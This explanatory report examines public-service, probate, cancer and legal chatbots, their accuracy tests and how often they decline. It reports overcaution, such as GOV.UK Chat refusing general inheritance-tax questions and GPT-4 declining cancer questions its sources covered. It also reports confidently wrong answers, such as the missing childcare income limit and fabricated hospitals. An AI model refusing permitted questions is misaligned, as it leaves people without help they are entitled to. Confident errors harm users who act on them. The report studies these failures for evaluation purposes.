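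Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer, told The Times around the time of the launch that the chatbot gave "misleading" answers to tax questions and seemed to be giving advice, as National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reported. His examples concerned capital gains tax and the income limit for tax-free childcare, according to Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*.

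Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes the childcare exchange from The Times in more detail. The chatbot was asked how a rise in income from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect a person's eligibility. It reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level. In fact, a parent loses eligibility if they expect their adjusted net income, which is roughly taxable income after certain deductions, to exceed £100,000. James Murray (2025) explained this limit publicly in *Childcare*, a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, which says that it applies to each parent separately and not to the household.

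The chatbot's conclusion may have been right. A rise from £99,000 to £100,000 reaches the limit without passing it, so the parent would stay eligible if those figures were their adjusted net income. But the reported answer did not mention the limit, and a parent at the limit needs to know that a small bonus or a little savings interest could end their eligibility.

The department told National Technology News that it disputed Neidle's description and that the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions. That is defensible if "appropriate" means that the conclusion was correct, but hard to defend by the team's own standard, which requires an answer to meet everything expected of published GOV.UK content. Before the launch, the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". However, none of the methods the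 team listed for the two pilots compared its answers with those of helpline staff.

The team added clarifying questions to deal with ambiguous wording, but the childcare question was clear. It lacked a fact about the person's finances, which the chatbot could detect only by checking the question against the limit in the guidance. The published accounts don't show whether the search missed the passage containing the limit or the model failed to apply it. Better search would fix a missed passage, but if the model had the passage and didn't apply the limit, it would need to be replaced with a better one or given a firmer instruction to check every condition.

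Other tests found similar gaps. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions in May 2026. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) reports that the chatbot correctly explained whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would arise. It didn't explain that a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value and that tax may therefore be due.

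Another question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter fuel payment, which helps with heating costs. People must repay it if their total taxable income is above £35,000, so someone with other income besides the pension might have to. The chatbot began with a confident no and only later suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold, which a hurried reader could miss. It would have been safer to start with the condition, as in "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less." LITRG found accuracy below 90% in its tests, though it acknowledged that it had asked far fewer questions than the government and only about tax.

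Which?, the consumer organisation, found the opposite problem when a writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The chatbot first replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, it said its response hadn't met the content guidelines, because it might be unclear, misleading or professional advice, and suggested rephrasing. The writer then asked how to reduce the estate's value for inheritance tax purposes and still got no answer. The earlier refusals probably came from question routing and the third from the check on the finished draft. Rephrasing was poor advice if the chatbot would refuse the subject anyway. It could instead have explained the general rules on inheritance tax and declined only to recommend what the person should do.

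In these cases, the chatbot was too cautious about inheritance tax and too confident about capital gains tax. Making the whole system stricter might have prevented the wrong answer about the house, but it would also have produced more refusals like those Which? received. Critics and journalists chose these few questions, so the answers don't show how common either problem is.

A wrong answer mainly harms the user. Which? explains that taxpayers who act on wrong advice must still pay any tax they owe and could face a tax penalty. The tax authority can be bound by its own incorrect advice in limited circumstances, but the chatbot's repeated reminders to check the official guidance make that unlikely. In the Air Canada case, by contrast, the tribunal didn't accept that the customer should have checked another page. A government team that considered only its own costs when deciding how heavily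 to penalise a chatbot's wrong answers would therefore set the penalty too low.

Warnings also have to overcome the public's trust in the website. In early research, some users thought the answers couldn't be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. After the team added a series of messages that users had to acknowledge, just under 80% of participants understood that the chatbot could be wrong, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). But even users who understand this have no way of telling that a particular answer lacks an income limit.

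### General models on government questions

People can also take these questions to a general chatbot. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, worked with American researchers to test how well models answer them from memory, without retrieving GOV.UK pages. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) took text from 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions and expected answers for people of different ages, incomes and backgrounds. The questions were written in the style of public forum posts to sound natural. Seven models answered 7,355 of the 22,066 questions, and four OpenAI models answered a sample of 500.

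The models hardly ever declined to answer. They attempted between 98.6% and 100% of the questions without examples of good answers in the prompt, and between 98.4% and 100% with three examples. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* slightly overstated this by reporting that the chatbots attempted every query.

The true abstention rate may be even lower, because the software that detected abstentions misclassified about one valid answer in 150 (0.67%) as an abstention. That error rate is as large as most of the abstention rates in the test. Without examples, only Kimi K2's rate, 1.37%, was clearly higher. But the software may also have missed some abstentions, because it counted one only when its confidence was at least 92.5%. Majithia and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

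Every question in this test came from a GOV.UK page that contained the answer, so a model that remembered the whole website would have been right to answer every time. But the models also answered when their memory was wrong. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which the Open Data Institute says is incorrect. The model also gave a small charity the standard tax return deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. As in the childcare example, the user's question was clear but lacked a fact that the answer depended on.

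To score accuracy, software split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the expected answer. Precision (P) was the share of the model's claims that those facts supported. Recall (R) was the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, capped at 1. The final score was 2PR/(P + R). If a model made eight claims, four of them supported, and the expected answer had five facts, precision would be 0.5, recall 0.8 and the score about 0.62.

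Average scores without examples ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, while each model's median was higher, from 0.86 to 0.96. Most answers were therefore good, but some were very poor. The scores can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90% because they aren't percentages of correct answers. A long answer could lose points for true statements missing from the expected answer, and the judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

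Six models wrote shorter answers when given the three examples, and five of them also scored lower. The examples showed the models what a good answer looked like and weren't designed to teach them when to decline, so the small rise in abstention that usually followed is weak evidence of how the same models would respond to a direct instruction to abstain.

GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, many times the share in this test. Some of that difference must come from the questions, since real users ask about things that GOV.UK covers poorly, while the test's questions were generated from GOV.UK pages. The Government Digital Service says that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but it hasn't published the scores. Running GOV.UK Chat and the general models on the same questions would be a fairer comparison, and the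 Open Data Institute has released its dataset and code. The test would also need questions that GOV.UK can't answer, with credit for declining them, and questions that depend on a fact the user has left out, with credit for asking for it.

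## The Alaska courts' probate chatbot

The Alaska Court System's chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on the property of someone who has died. The court planned it as a three-month project but took well over a year, launching it in January 2026. The court had only a small team to check the chatbot and ended up relying on a list of about 16 questions. By comparison, the GOV.UK Chat team reviewed more than a thousand answers in each of its pilots.

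According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted a low-cost counterpart to Alaska's family law helpline, where court employees give free guidance about matters such as divorce. The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit, provided the first grant. Tom Martin, a lawyer who founded the legal technology company LawDroid, built the software.

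### A knowledge base of questions and answers

The court's legal team extracted frequently asked questions from its documents and paired them with approved answers, according to *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, the Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a webinar about the project. Some of the court's web pages already had this form, such as *Getting Started*, which has an entry for "Where do I file the probate case?" The format should help the search, because a user's question is usually more similar to another question than to a paragraph of policy.

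The drawback is the work of keeping the answers up to date. Beagle+, a legal chatbot for British Columbia featured in the same webinar, uses software to check legal websites for changes every night. AVA depends more on manual work. If the court changed a web page and nobody updated the matching answer, AVA could give the old rule and link to the page with the new one.

AVA also asks users for missing facts. When someone asks "Do I need to go to court?", it asks about the type of probate, the value of the estate and the paperwork.

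### The law school that doesn't exist

The team wanted AVA to use only the court's material, but it added information from elsewhere. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts who worked on the project, told NBC News that the team "had trouble with hallucinations, regardless of the model". Alaska has no law school, but when the team asked where to get legal help, AVA said there was one and suggested its alumni network.

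Most other states do have one, so the advice probably reflects a pattern the model learned in training. Martin worked to confine AVA to the court's probate documents and keep it from searching the wider web, but turning off web search doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

It is unclear from Souza's account whether the search or the model was at fault, as with GOV.UK Chat's missing income limit. If the search found nothing about legal help, the court could fix the problem by writing an approved answer that lists real sources of help.

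AVA also made mistakes that didn't depend on outside material. The Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that it inferred incorrect legal principles in the first tests. The court's pages explain when people can use an affidavit to collect personal property without a court case. A model could, for instance, wrongly apply that rule to a house, which isn't legally personal property.

### What the team changed

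Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, reported in February 2025 that AVA was in its final testing phase. The team was then still comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for accuracy and tone, and AVA didn't launch for another 11 months. Martin told NBC News that some models follow rules much better than others, and that a legal chatbot needs one that follows them and can still explain itself in plain language. Models differ measurably in how often they decline to answer, but if the hallucinations occurred regardless of the model, choosing the best one wasn't enough to prevent them.

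The team also removed condolences from AVA's responses, because they annoyed test users who were tired of hearing them from everyone else. Even a change in tone like this calls for another accuracy test, because Moon found that a single added line can sharply change how often a model abstains.

The court also restricted AVA's scope, so some of its refusals are a matter of policy. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that AVA can't give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case, predict the outcome or review their forms. It also can't answer questions about other types of cases or other states' laws.

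Each answer links to the court pages it relied on. According to Runyon, the court found that telling the model to cite its sources can help confirm accuracy and increase users' confidence. But a link doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the Air Canada case showed.

According to a summary of a second webinar, also by the Cyberjustice Laboratory, the approved knowledge base "dramatically reduced" hallucinations, but the summary gives no figures. That webinar took place in February 2025, and the long delay that followed suggests that many errors remained.

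### From 91 questions to 16

To test AVA, the team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, team members put each question to AVA, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then refined the chatbot. They repeated this over several rounds.

The long list in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) has 89 numbered entries, and two of the questions appear twice word for word. Many are specific to Alaska, such as who inherits shares in an Alaska Native corporation and whether an estate can lease out a fishing permit. Some are nearly the same question in different words, which is useful for checking whether the chatbot answers consistently. Runyon lists inconsistent responses among the problems the team had to fix.

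About ten entries fall outside probate. They include "Can you represent me?", a question about whether a sister committed a crime by taking an uncle's truck, and "My husband hits me." If AVA answered the last only by saying that it covers probate, it would stay within its scope but fail someone in danger. It should at least direct the person to emergency help and to the court's information on protective orders.

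Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, told NBC News that checking the replies to all 91 questions took too long. Martin estimated that 20 queries cost about 11 cents under one setup, so a full run would cost only about 50 cents, but people had to read every answer. If each took five minutes, 91 answers would take more than seven and a half hours, and 16 would take 80 minutes.

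Sato's team settled on 16 questions. The podcast's page gives the number as 15, but the short list that Court Leader posted has 16. Sato described them as a mix of questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones that people may ask often. They include "My mom died and I don't know what to do" and "Which creditors do I pay first?"

The cut removed nearly all the questions that AVA should decline to answer. The closest remaining one is "Is the Guardian paid?", which may concern a different type of case. The team can therefore use the short list to find wrong answers and over-abstention, but not to check whether AVA still declines when it should. "Where do I get legal help?" isn't on either posted list, so the team could rerun both without directly checking whether AVA still mentions the imaginary law school.

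### What 16 correct answers would show

Keeping the same short list of questions helps the team notice when a correct answer becomes wrong. If AVA answers the question about creditors correctly one month and wrongly after an edit to its instructions, the team knows which answer to examine. The questions haven't become harder, but replies can vary by chance, so it is worth asking the failed question several more times.

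The same list is a poor measure of how often AVA is wrong. The court doesn't appear to have published AVA's scores, but suppose it got all 16 right. If the questions were a random sample of what users ask, and AVA's true error rate were e, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be (1 − e)¹⁶. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

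e = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

AVA could therefore be wrong on about one question in six and still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. With one wrong answer out of 16, the upper limit would be 26%. Longer lists narrow the range considerably:

| Questions, all answered correctly | Highest compatible error rate | Chance of catching an error if 5% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 56% |
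| 91 | 3.2% | 99% |
| 299 | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |

Marz told NBC News that a project like this needed to be "100% accurate". No test can establish that, and even ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 correct answers in a row.

The 16 questions weren't a random sample, so 17% isn't a valid upper limit for AVA. The list was harder than an ordinary day's questions because it included past failures and complicated questions, but it also became easier as the team corrected AVA's answers to the questions it tested. After several rounds, the corrections probably outweigh the added difficulty. In the extreme case, LawDroid could add an approved answer for each of the 16 questions, and a perfect score would be almost no evidence of how well AVA answers any others.

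Software could run the full list after every change and flag replies that differ in substance from earlier approved ones. People would then read only those, and the court could learn more from the same hours of reading. In a follow-up article, Runyon recommends automated checks against the source documents, regular human review of a sample, and closer review of high-risk conversations.

The court could also draw 16 new questions at random each month from the transcripts it keeps. After a year, staff would have checked 192 answers to real users. If all were right, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.5%, assuming AVA and the mix of questions had stayed the same. By comparison, legal experts have reviewed over 5,300 of Beagle+'s interactions, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory.

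### When the model changes

AVA will probably change within a year because it relies on models from outside companies, which keep releasing new versions and retiring old ones. Martin told NBC News that the team expects to check it regularly and may have to update the prompts or the models, so it won't be "a purely hands-off situation".

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions and documents. A new model may be better on average but still get wrong something the old one got right, or interpret the same instruction differently. If a new model spoiled 5% of AVA's answers, a random set of 16 questions would have only about a 56% chance of including at least one affected question.

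The short list is therefore best for small edits, and a change of model justifies running all 91 questions. Before switching, the team could run both models on the same questions with the same retrieved passages and compare the answers. The comparison should include questions AVA ought to decline, since a more capable model might be more likely to answer them. If checking the answers takes weeks, the court has to start weeks before the old model's retirement date.

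### A smaller job for AVA

Shortly before the launch, Marz told NBC News that the court had shifted its goals. It had wanted AVA to hear about a person's situation and help with it, as its human facilitators do. "We're not confident that the bots can work in that fashion," Marz said, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. Marz thought newer models might eventually change this.

AVA explains procedures, identifies useful forms and directs people to the court's pages. The court tells users that AVA may make mistakes and that they should double-check its answers. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that Alaska kept this warning even after careful testing, since no system can guarantee perfect answers.

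This retreat is sensible, but it leaves much of the checking to people who may know nothing about probate. Someone who follows the links might notice that none of the pages mentions a law school, but a missing exception is much harder to spot. If users have to read the pages anyway, AVA mainly saves them the trouble of finding the right ones.

No one appears to have published figures on how often AVA has declined a question or given a wrong answer since its launch. The court says it may work with outside organisations to audit AVA's answers and publish a report. Nevada's court administration has already partnered on such an audit. *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026) examines a chatbot for people with family law or probate cases in that state.

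## Audits of cancer and legal chatbots that counted refusals

Audits of medical and legal chatbots have counted both refusals and errors. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) tested six chatbots on questions about cancer, and reviewers found no errors in the answers from the one that declined most often. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial legal research tools, with GPT-4 for comparison. The legal tool that declined most often made as many errors as one that answered far more questions.

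### What each study counted

Both studies report a hallucination rate, but they define hallucination differently. Nishisako and colleagues counted invented names, incorrect information and claims without evidence that might lead to medical harm. They counted harmful claims even when hedged, such as a reply that eating a lot of sugar "may potentially" speed up a cancer's growth. They classed vague but harmless replies as "unclear" and counted them as answers but not as errors.

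Magesh and colleagues counted any false statement, however minor, and any citation that didn't support its claim. They classed refusals as "incomplete", along with irrelevant replies and correct answers that cited no source.

| Reply | Cancer study | Legal study |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false statement | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| True, but cites a source that doesn't support it | Citations not assessed | Hallucination |
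| True, but cites no source | Not an error | Incomplete |
| "I can't find any information on this" | No response | Incomplete, but correct if the question has a false premise |

The cancer study's 13% hallucination rate is therefore not necessarily better than the legal study's 17%. Both studies also divide hallucinations by all the questions asked. A chatbot can lower that figure just by declining more questions, so readers also need the error rate among the questions it answered.

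### Six chatbots and 62 cancer questions

Japan's National Cancer Center runs the Cancer Information Service, a website whose pages medical professionals write and review. The study's three authors all work at the centre, so they were testing their own organisation's material. They built chatbots that answered from this site, from the top ten Google results or from no documents, and made a GPT-4 and a GPT-3.5 version of each.

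The audit used 62 questions in Japanese, half based on the site's own content and half on common concerns from Yahoo! Answers that the site didn't cover. The standard instruction included "If you don't know the answer, just say that you don't know". Each chatbot replied once to each question.

| Source and model | Unanswered, of 62 | Unanswered although the cancer site had the answer, of 31 | Hallucinations, of 62 | Error rate among answers |
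|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer site, GPT-4 | 40 (65%) | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer site, GPT-3.5 | 32 (52%) | 1 | 2 (3%) | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 32 (52%) | 17 | 8 (13%) | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 12 (19%) | 3 | 14 (23%) | 28% |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 23 (37%) | 37% |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 25 (40%) | 40% |

The hallucination rates in the study's abstract, 6% and 10% for the Google chatbots, cover only the questions that the cancer site could answer. The rates were more than twice as high among all the answers the chatbots gave.

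Despite the instruction, the chatbots without documents never declined. When asked to recommend a hospital for bile duct cancer in a particular part of Sapporo, they listed three, including one the researchers classed as nonexistent. GPT-4 declined when given either source. GPT-3.5 with the cancer site also declined, but more helpfully, by suggesting the user contact a cancer support centre.

The zero in the table comes from only 22 answers. By the calculation used earlier for Alaska's 16 test questions, it is compatible with an error rate of up to 13%. The judging was also less thorough than the abstract suggests with its mention of two independent reviewers. According to the limitations section, a single reviewer classified the responses, and according to the methods section, a second author helped with ambiguous ones. The paper also gives the total number of hallucinations as 72 in one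 place and 76 in another. These problems are unlikely to change the finding of a large gap between the cancer site and the other sources.

### What the narrow source gained and lost

Restricting a chatbot to one reliable site reduces errors by keeping bad pages away from the model and by leaving it nothing to answer from when the site doesn't cover the question. The chatbots using the cancer site declined all 31 questions that the site didn't cover. These made up most of their refusals, which totaled 40 for GPT-4 and 32 for GPT-3.5.

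Refusals alone can't explain the lower error rate. GPT-3.5 with the cancer site and GPT-4 with Google each answered 30 questions, but the first hallucinated on 2 and the second on 8. The cancer-site chatbot answered only questions it had good material for, while 16 of the Google chatbot's answers were to questions the cancer site didn't cover.

Web search helped much more on questions that the cancer site covered. On those questions, the two Google chatbots hallucinated in 12% of their answers, compared with 44% for the chatbots without documents. On the other questions, the rates were 45% and 34%, respectively. There are too few answers to conclude that searching increased hallucinations on these questions, but there is no sign that it reduced them.

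The likely reason is that the web has plenty of bad advice on subjects that lack good evidence. Nishisako and colleagues didn't check the pages their Google chatbots used, but they acknowledge that the search results included unapproved treatments and exaggerated claims. When asked which mushroom was most effective against cancer, both Google chatbots named turkey tail, an answer the researchers judged to have no evidence behind it. If a web page had made that claim, the chatbots repeated it accurately, and a firmer instruction to keep to the documents wouldn't have prevented the error. A relevance filter would probably have kept such a page too, since it was about exactly what the user asked.

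The restriction is worthwhile if wrong answers do enough harm to outweigh the loss of acceptable ones. On the 31 questions that the cancer site didn't cover, GPT-4 with Google gave 10 answers without a hallucination and 6 with one. Replacing all 16 with refusals is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than 1.7 times as much harm as an acceptable one does good. For GPT-3.5, which gave 11 of each, the harm only has to be greater than the good. Wrong answers about cancer should easily exceed both thresholds. The thresholds may be even lower, because the "acceptable" answers include some that the researchers found unclear.

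People with those 31 questions still need help, and if they get only a refusal they may turn to the same web pages that led to the Google chatbots' errors. Of the 116 refusals across all six chatbots, only 18 included further information, such as advice to consult a doctor. Nishisako and colleagues suggest prepared replies that explain when evidence is lacking. The centre could also write pages about garlic, mushrooms and other popular remedies, so that the chatbot could answer more questions without drawing on the rest of the web.

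Nishisako and colleagues suggest that retrieval or the structure of the database may have caused GPT-4's nine needless refusals. But GPT-3.5 used the same site and answered 30 of the 31 covered questions, with only two hallucinations. It probably wasn't answering from memory, because it declined every question that the site didn't cover. The search therefore seems to have found usable passages for most of the questions, and GPT-4 was less likely to answer from them.

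Over-abstention could be worse with real patients. The researchers made the covered questions by rewording the site's content, and a frightened person is less likely to use the same terms as the page with the answer.

### Two legal tools with 34 hallucinations each

Magesh and colleagues asked each legal tool 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they could not choose ones they knew the tools would get wrong. Eighty were general questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 were about the law in a particular place or at a particular time. Another 22 had a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a court opinion.

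Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, both search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practical guides by the company's own lawyers. GPT-4 had no documents. These are the results for the versions available in spring 2024:

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
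|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 questions, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate responses. If Lexis+ AI had refused questions at random until it gave as few complete responses as Ask Practical Law AI, it would have hallucinated on about 15 questions. The last column slightly overstates the error rate among answers, because some incomplete responses were correct answers without citations.

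Ask Practical Law AI's extra refusals did little to improve its accuracy because most were on questions its collection didn't cover. It gave incomplete responses to all 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another and to 24 of the 30 requests for simple facts, details that a library of practical guides is unlikely to contain. But on the 20 bar exam questions, it gave only 5 incomplete responses and hallucinated on 9. For this set, it usually found material that looked relevant and then answered wrongly.

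One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but the tool retrieved guides to motions to dismiss in areas such as bankruptcy and patents. The tool's collection may well have covered negligence, in which case it failed to find the right guide.

In another case, the tool retrieved the right documents, but its answer was wrong. The answer stated that the "undue burden" test still applied to abortion restrictions, and cited three guides that all discussed the Supreme Court's reversal of the decisions behind that test. A user who saw three citations would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 49% of this tool's hallucinated responses. A stricter relevance filter can't fix an error that comes from misreading a relevant passage.

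This also helps explain why a narrow, expert-written collection worked so much better in the cancer study. Every question in that study either reworded material from the site or covered a subject the site didn't, so the chatbot could avoid nearly all the difficult cases by refusing when the site had no relevant material. Many legal questions fell between these two types, because related guides were available but the answer depended on the right issue, court and date.

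Ask Practical Law AI's refusals had some value. If an accurate answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and an incomplete response scores zero, Ask Practical Law AI scores −62, ahead of Westlaw's tool at −113 and GPT-4 at −163. Only Lexis+ AI, at 29, beats the zero that a tool would score by declining every question. If a wrong answer loses only one point, Ask Practical Law AI comes last with 6 points, compared with 97 for Lexis+ AI.

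Westlaw's responses averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. The audit counted a whole response as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement, so longer responses had more chances to fail. If each claim had a 3% chance of being false, a response with 5 claims would contain an error 14% of the time, and one with 10 claims 26% of the time. A developer might reduce these errors by asking for shorter answers, without increasing refusals.

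GPT-4's instructions also partly explain its low share of incomplete responses. Magesh and colleagues told it "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", the opposite of the cancer chatbots' instructions. Its results therefore don't show how often it would have hallucinated if it had been allowed to decline.

Legal documents create a further problem for filters, because an overturned decision can match a question as closely as a valid one. Lexis+ AI presented a Californian rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated claims from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the text first and then left out citations to cases that Westlaw had flagged as invalid. If so, a feature meant to protect users removed the citations that could have alerted them to the errors.

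### The companies' claims and the revised study

The companies and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and said in 2024 that it was promising real links, not perfection. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI met that standard by linking to a real case, although a different judge wrote the opinion. Magesh and colleagues reasonably object that a tool could keep this narrow promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in response to every question.

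Thomson Reuters executives used the word "hallucination" inconsistently. One seemed to reserve it for invented cases and laws, while another applied it to any plausible but completely false response.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. One could object that a library of practical guides shouldn't have to answer every kind of legal question. The researchers point out that Thomson Reuters marketed the product for general legal research, but its limited collection clearly contributed to its many incomplete responses.

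After the first version of the preprint came out, Thomson Reuters provided access to the Westlaw tool. Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested it in late May and added the results to a version dated 3 June. The Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but gave more than twice as many accurate responses.

When the researchers added Westlaw, they rechecked every response they had labelled a hallucination, and the results barely changed. The version published in 2025 also reports hallucination rates without the few questions they had reworded after registering them. The rates fall to 16% for Lexis+ AI, 15% for Ask Practical Law AI, 31% for Westlaw and 39% for GPT-4, but the main findings stay the same.

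A fourth reviewer, who hadn't seen the original labels, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 responses. That is good agreement for such difficult material, but a difference of a few points between tools could still come from the grading. The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues say their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily use.

LexisNexis released a "second generation" of its tool after testing finished in April 2024. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), published in the online law and technology journal LLRX, urges caution because the study appears to cover older versions. The scores in the table are now more than two years old and shouldn't guide anyone's choice of product.

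### Legal research tools since 2024

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reviews several later studies. In a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 law students completed legal tasks. Those using Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, produced about as many hallucinations as those working without AI, while those using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced more. The trial measured the students' finished work, so the results also reflect any corrections they made. Guo and Rodrigues tested tools on contracts with missing information, such as a blacked-out limit on liability. The tools tended to invent the missing term instead of stating that it was unavailable, which is a more direct failure to abstain.

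Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, tested newer products in July 2025 for *VLAIR* (2025). Six law firms helped prepare 200 research questions with model answers, and Vals AI later discarded one question. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product each came from. Three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%.

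These percentages are shares of the available points, not of correct answers. Graders gave each response up to 3 points for accuracy, with 2 for one that reached the right conclusion but had minor errors or omissions. A product could therefore score 80% even if most of its responses were flawed, for example if 40% earned full marks and the other 60% earned 2 points each. The scores don't establish LLRX's reading that about one response in five contains errors. They also can't be compared with Lexis+ AI's 65%, which counts only responses that were free of false statements and properly cited.

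The Vals products rarely declined to answer. Alexi reported being unable to find the right documents for 2 questions, and ChatGPT and Midpage did so for 8 each. Midpage also failed to respond to another 3 for technical reasons, and Counsel Stack had 4 technical failures. Midpage's total of 11, the highest, is less than 6% of the questions. The products may have improved since 2024, but the test also made the search easier by specifying which jurisdiction's law to consult. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment and then answered from memory. Graders gave some of these replies partial marks, and a lawyer would at least know to check them.

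ChatGPT could search the open web, whereas the legal products often kept to their own databases. Unlike in the cancer study, searching more widely didn't lower accuracy overall, though the legal products scored an average of 6 points higher for citation quality. ChatGPT's citations scored higher only on questions that needed the latest information. On a question about hospital financial assistance laws in all 50 states, ChatGPT correctly found the two states whose laws were still in force, but it cited an article instead of the laws themselves. The legal products missed at least one state. A chatbot limited to a restricted collection can therefore give an incomplete answer that looks complete, as well as refuse to answer.

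The Vals test can't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues examined have improved, because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in it. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. Companies with poor results have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores may make the market look better than it is.

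The accuracy scoring gives zero points both for no response and for a substantively wrong one, the same flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in general benchmarks. For a lawyer, a wrong answer is worse than a refusal because it could end up in a court filing, whereas a refusal means another search.

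## How prompts, retrieval and model choice change abstention

The legal audit compared finished products that differed in several ways. The cancer audit varied the source and the model separately, but used only 62 questions. *DeclineCraft*, a benchmark that Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro of Purdue University released in October 2026, is larger and better controlled. They gave the same 1,000 questions to 27 language models with no search, one search or several, and they knew which 300 of the questions the knowledge base couldn't answer.

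### Questions with no answer yet

Questions that a chatbot certainly can't answer are hard to write, because the model may have learned facts in training that are missing from the documents. In do Rosario and colleagues' test, Gemini's product gave 33 correct answers that weren't in the documents.

The Purdue researchers got round this by using Minecraft, a video game whose makers keep adding items and creatures. Their knowledge base is the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025, which had 2,642 pages. The 300 unanswerable questions come from 170 pages that first appeared after that date, and the 700 answerable ones come from the older pages.

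Each question starts with a short scenario based on the older pages. In one, a player riding a horse across the plains asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armor until July 2025. The older pages give values for leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so the search returns passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. The furniture shop's chatbot had the same problem when a customer asked about a headboard and the search returned a rule about pillows.

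Some of the models might have been trained on the newer pages, so the researchers asked every model the 300 questions without any documents. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest score, 19.8%, although its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. Its correct answers must have been guesses, such as assuming that a copper tool works like an iron one. Since guessing alone could produce the highest score, there is no sign that any of the models had learned the new pages.

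The main tests let the models use their own knowledge as well as the retrieved passages, and told them to refuse if neither contained the answer. The researchers then measured three things:

- The correct abstention rate is the share of the 300 unanswerable questions on which the model acknowledges that it lacks the information.
- The answerable attempt rate is the share of the 700 answerable questions that the model tries to answer.
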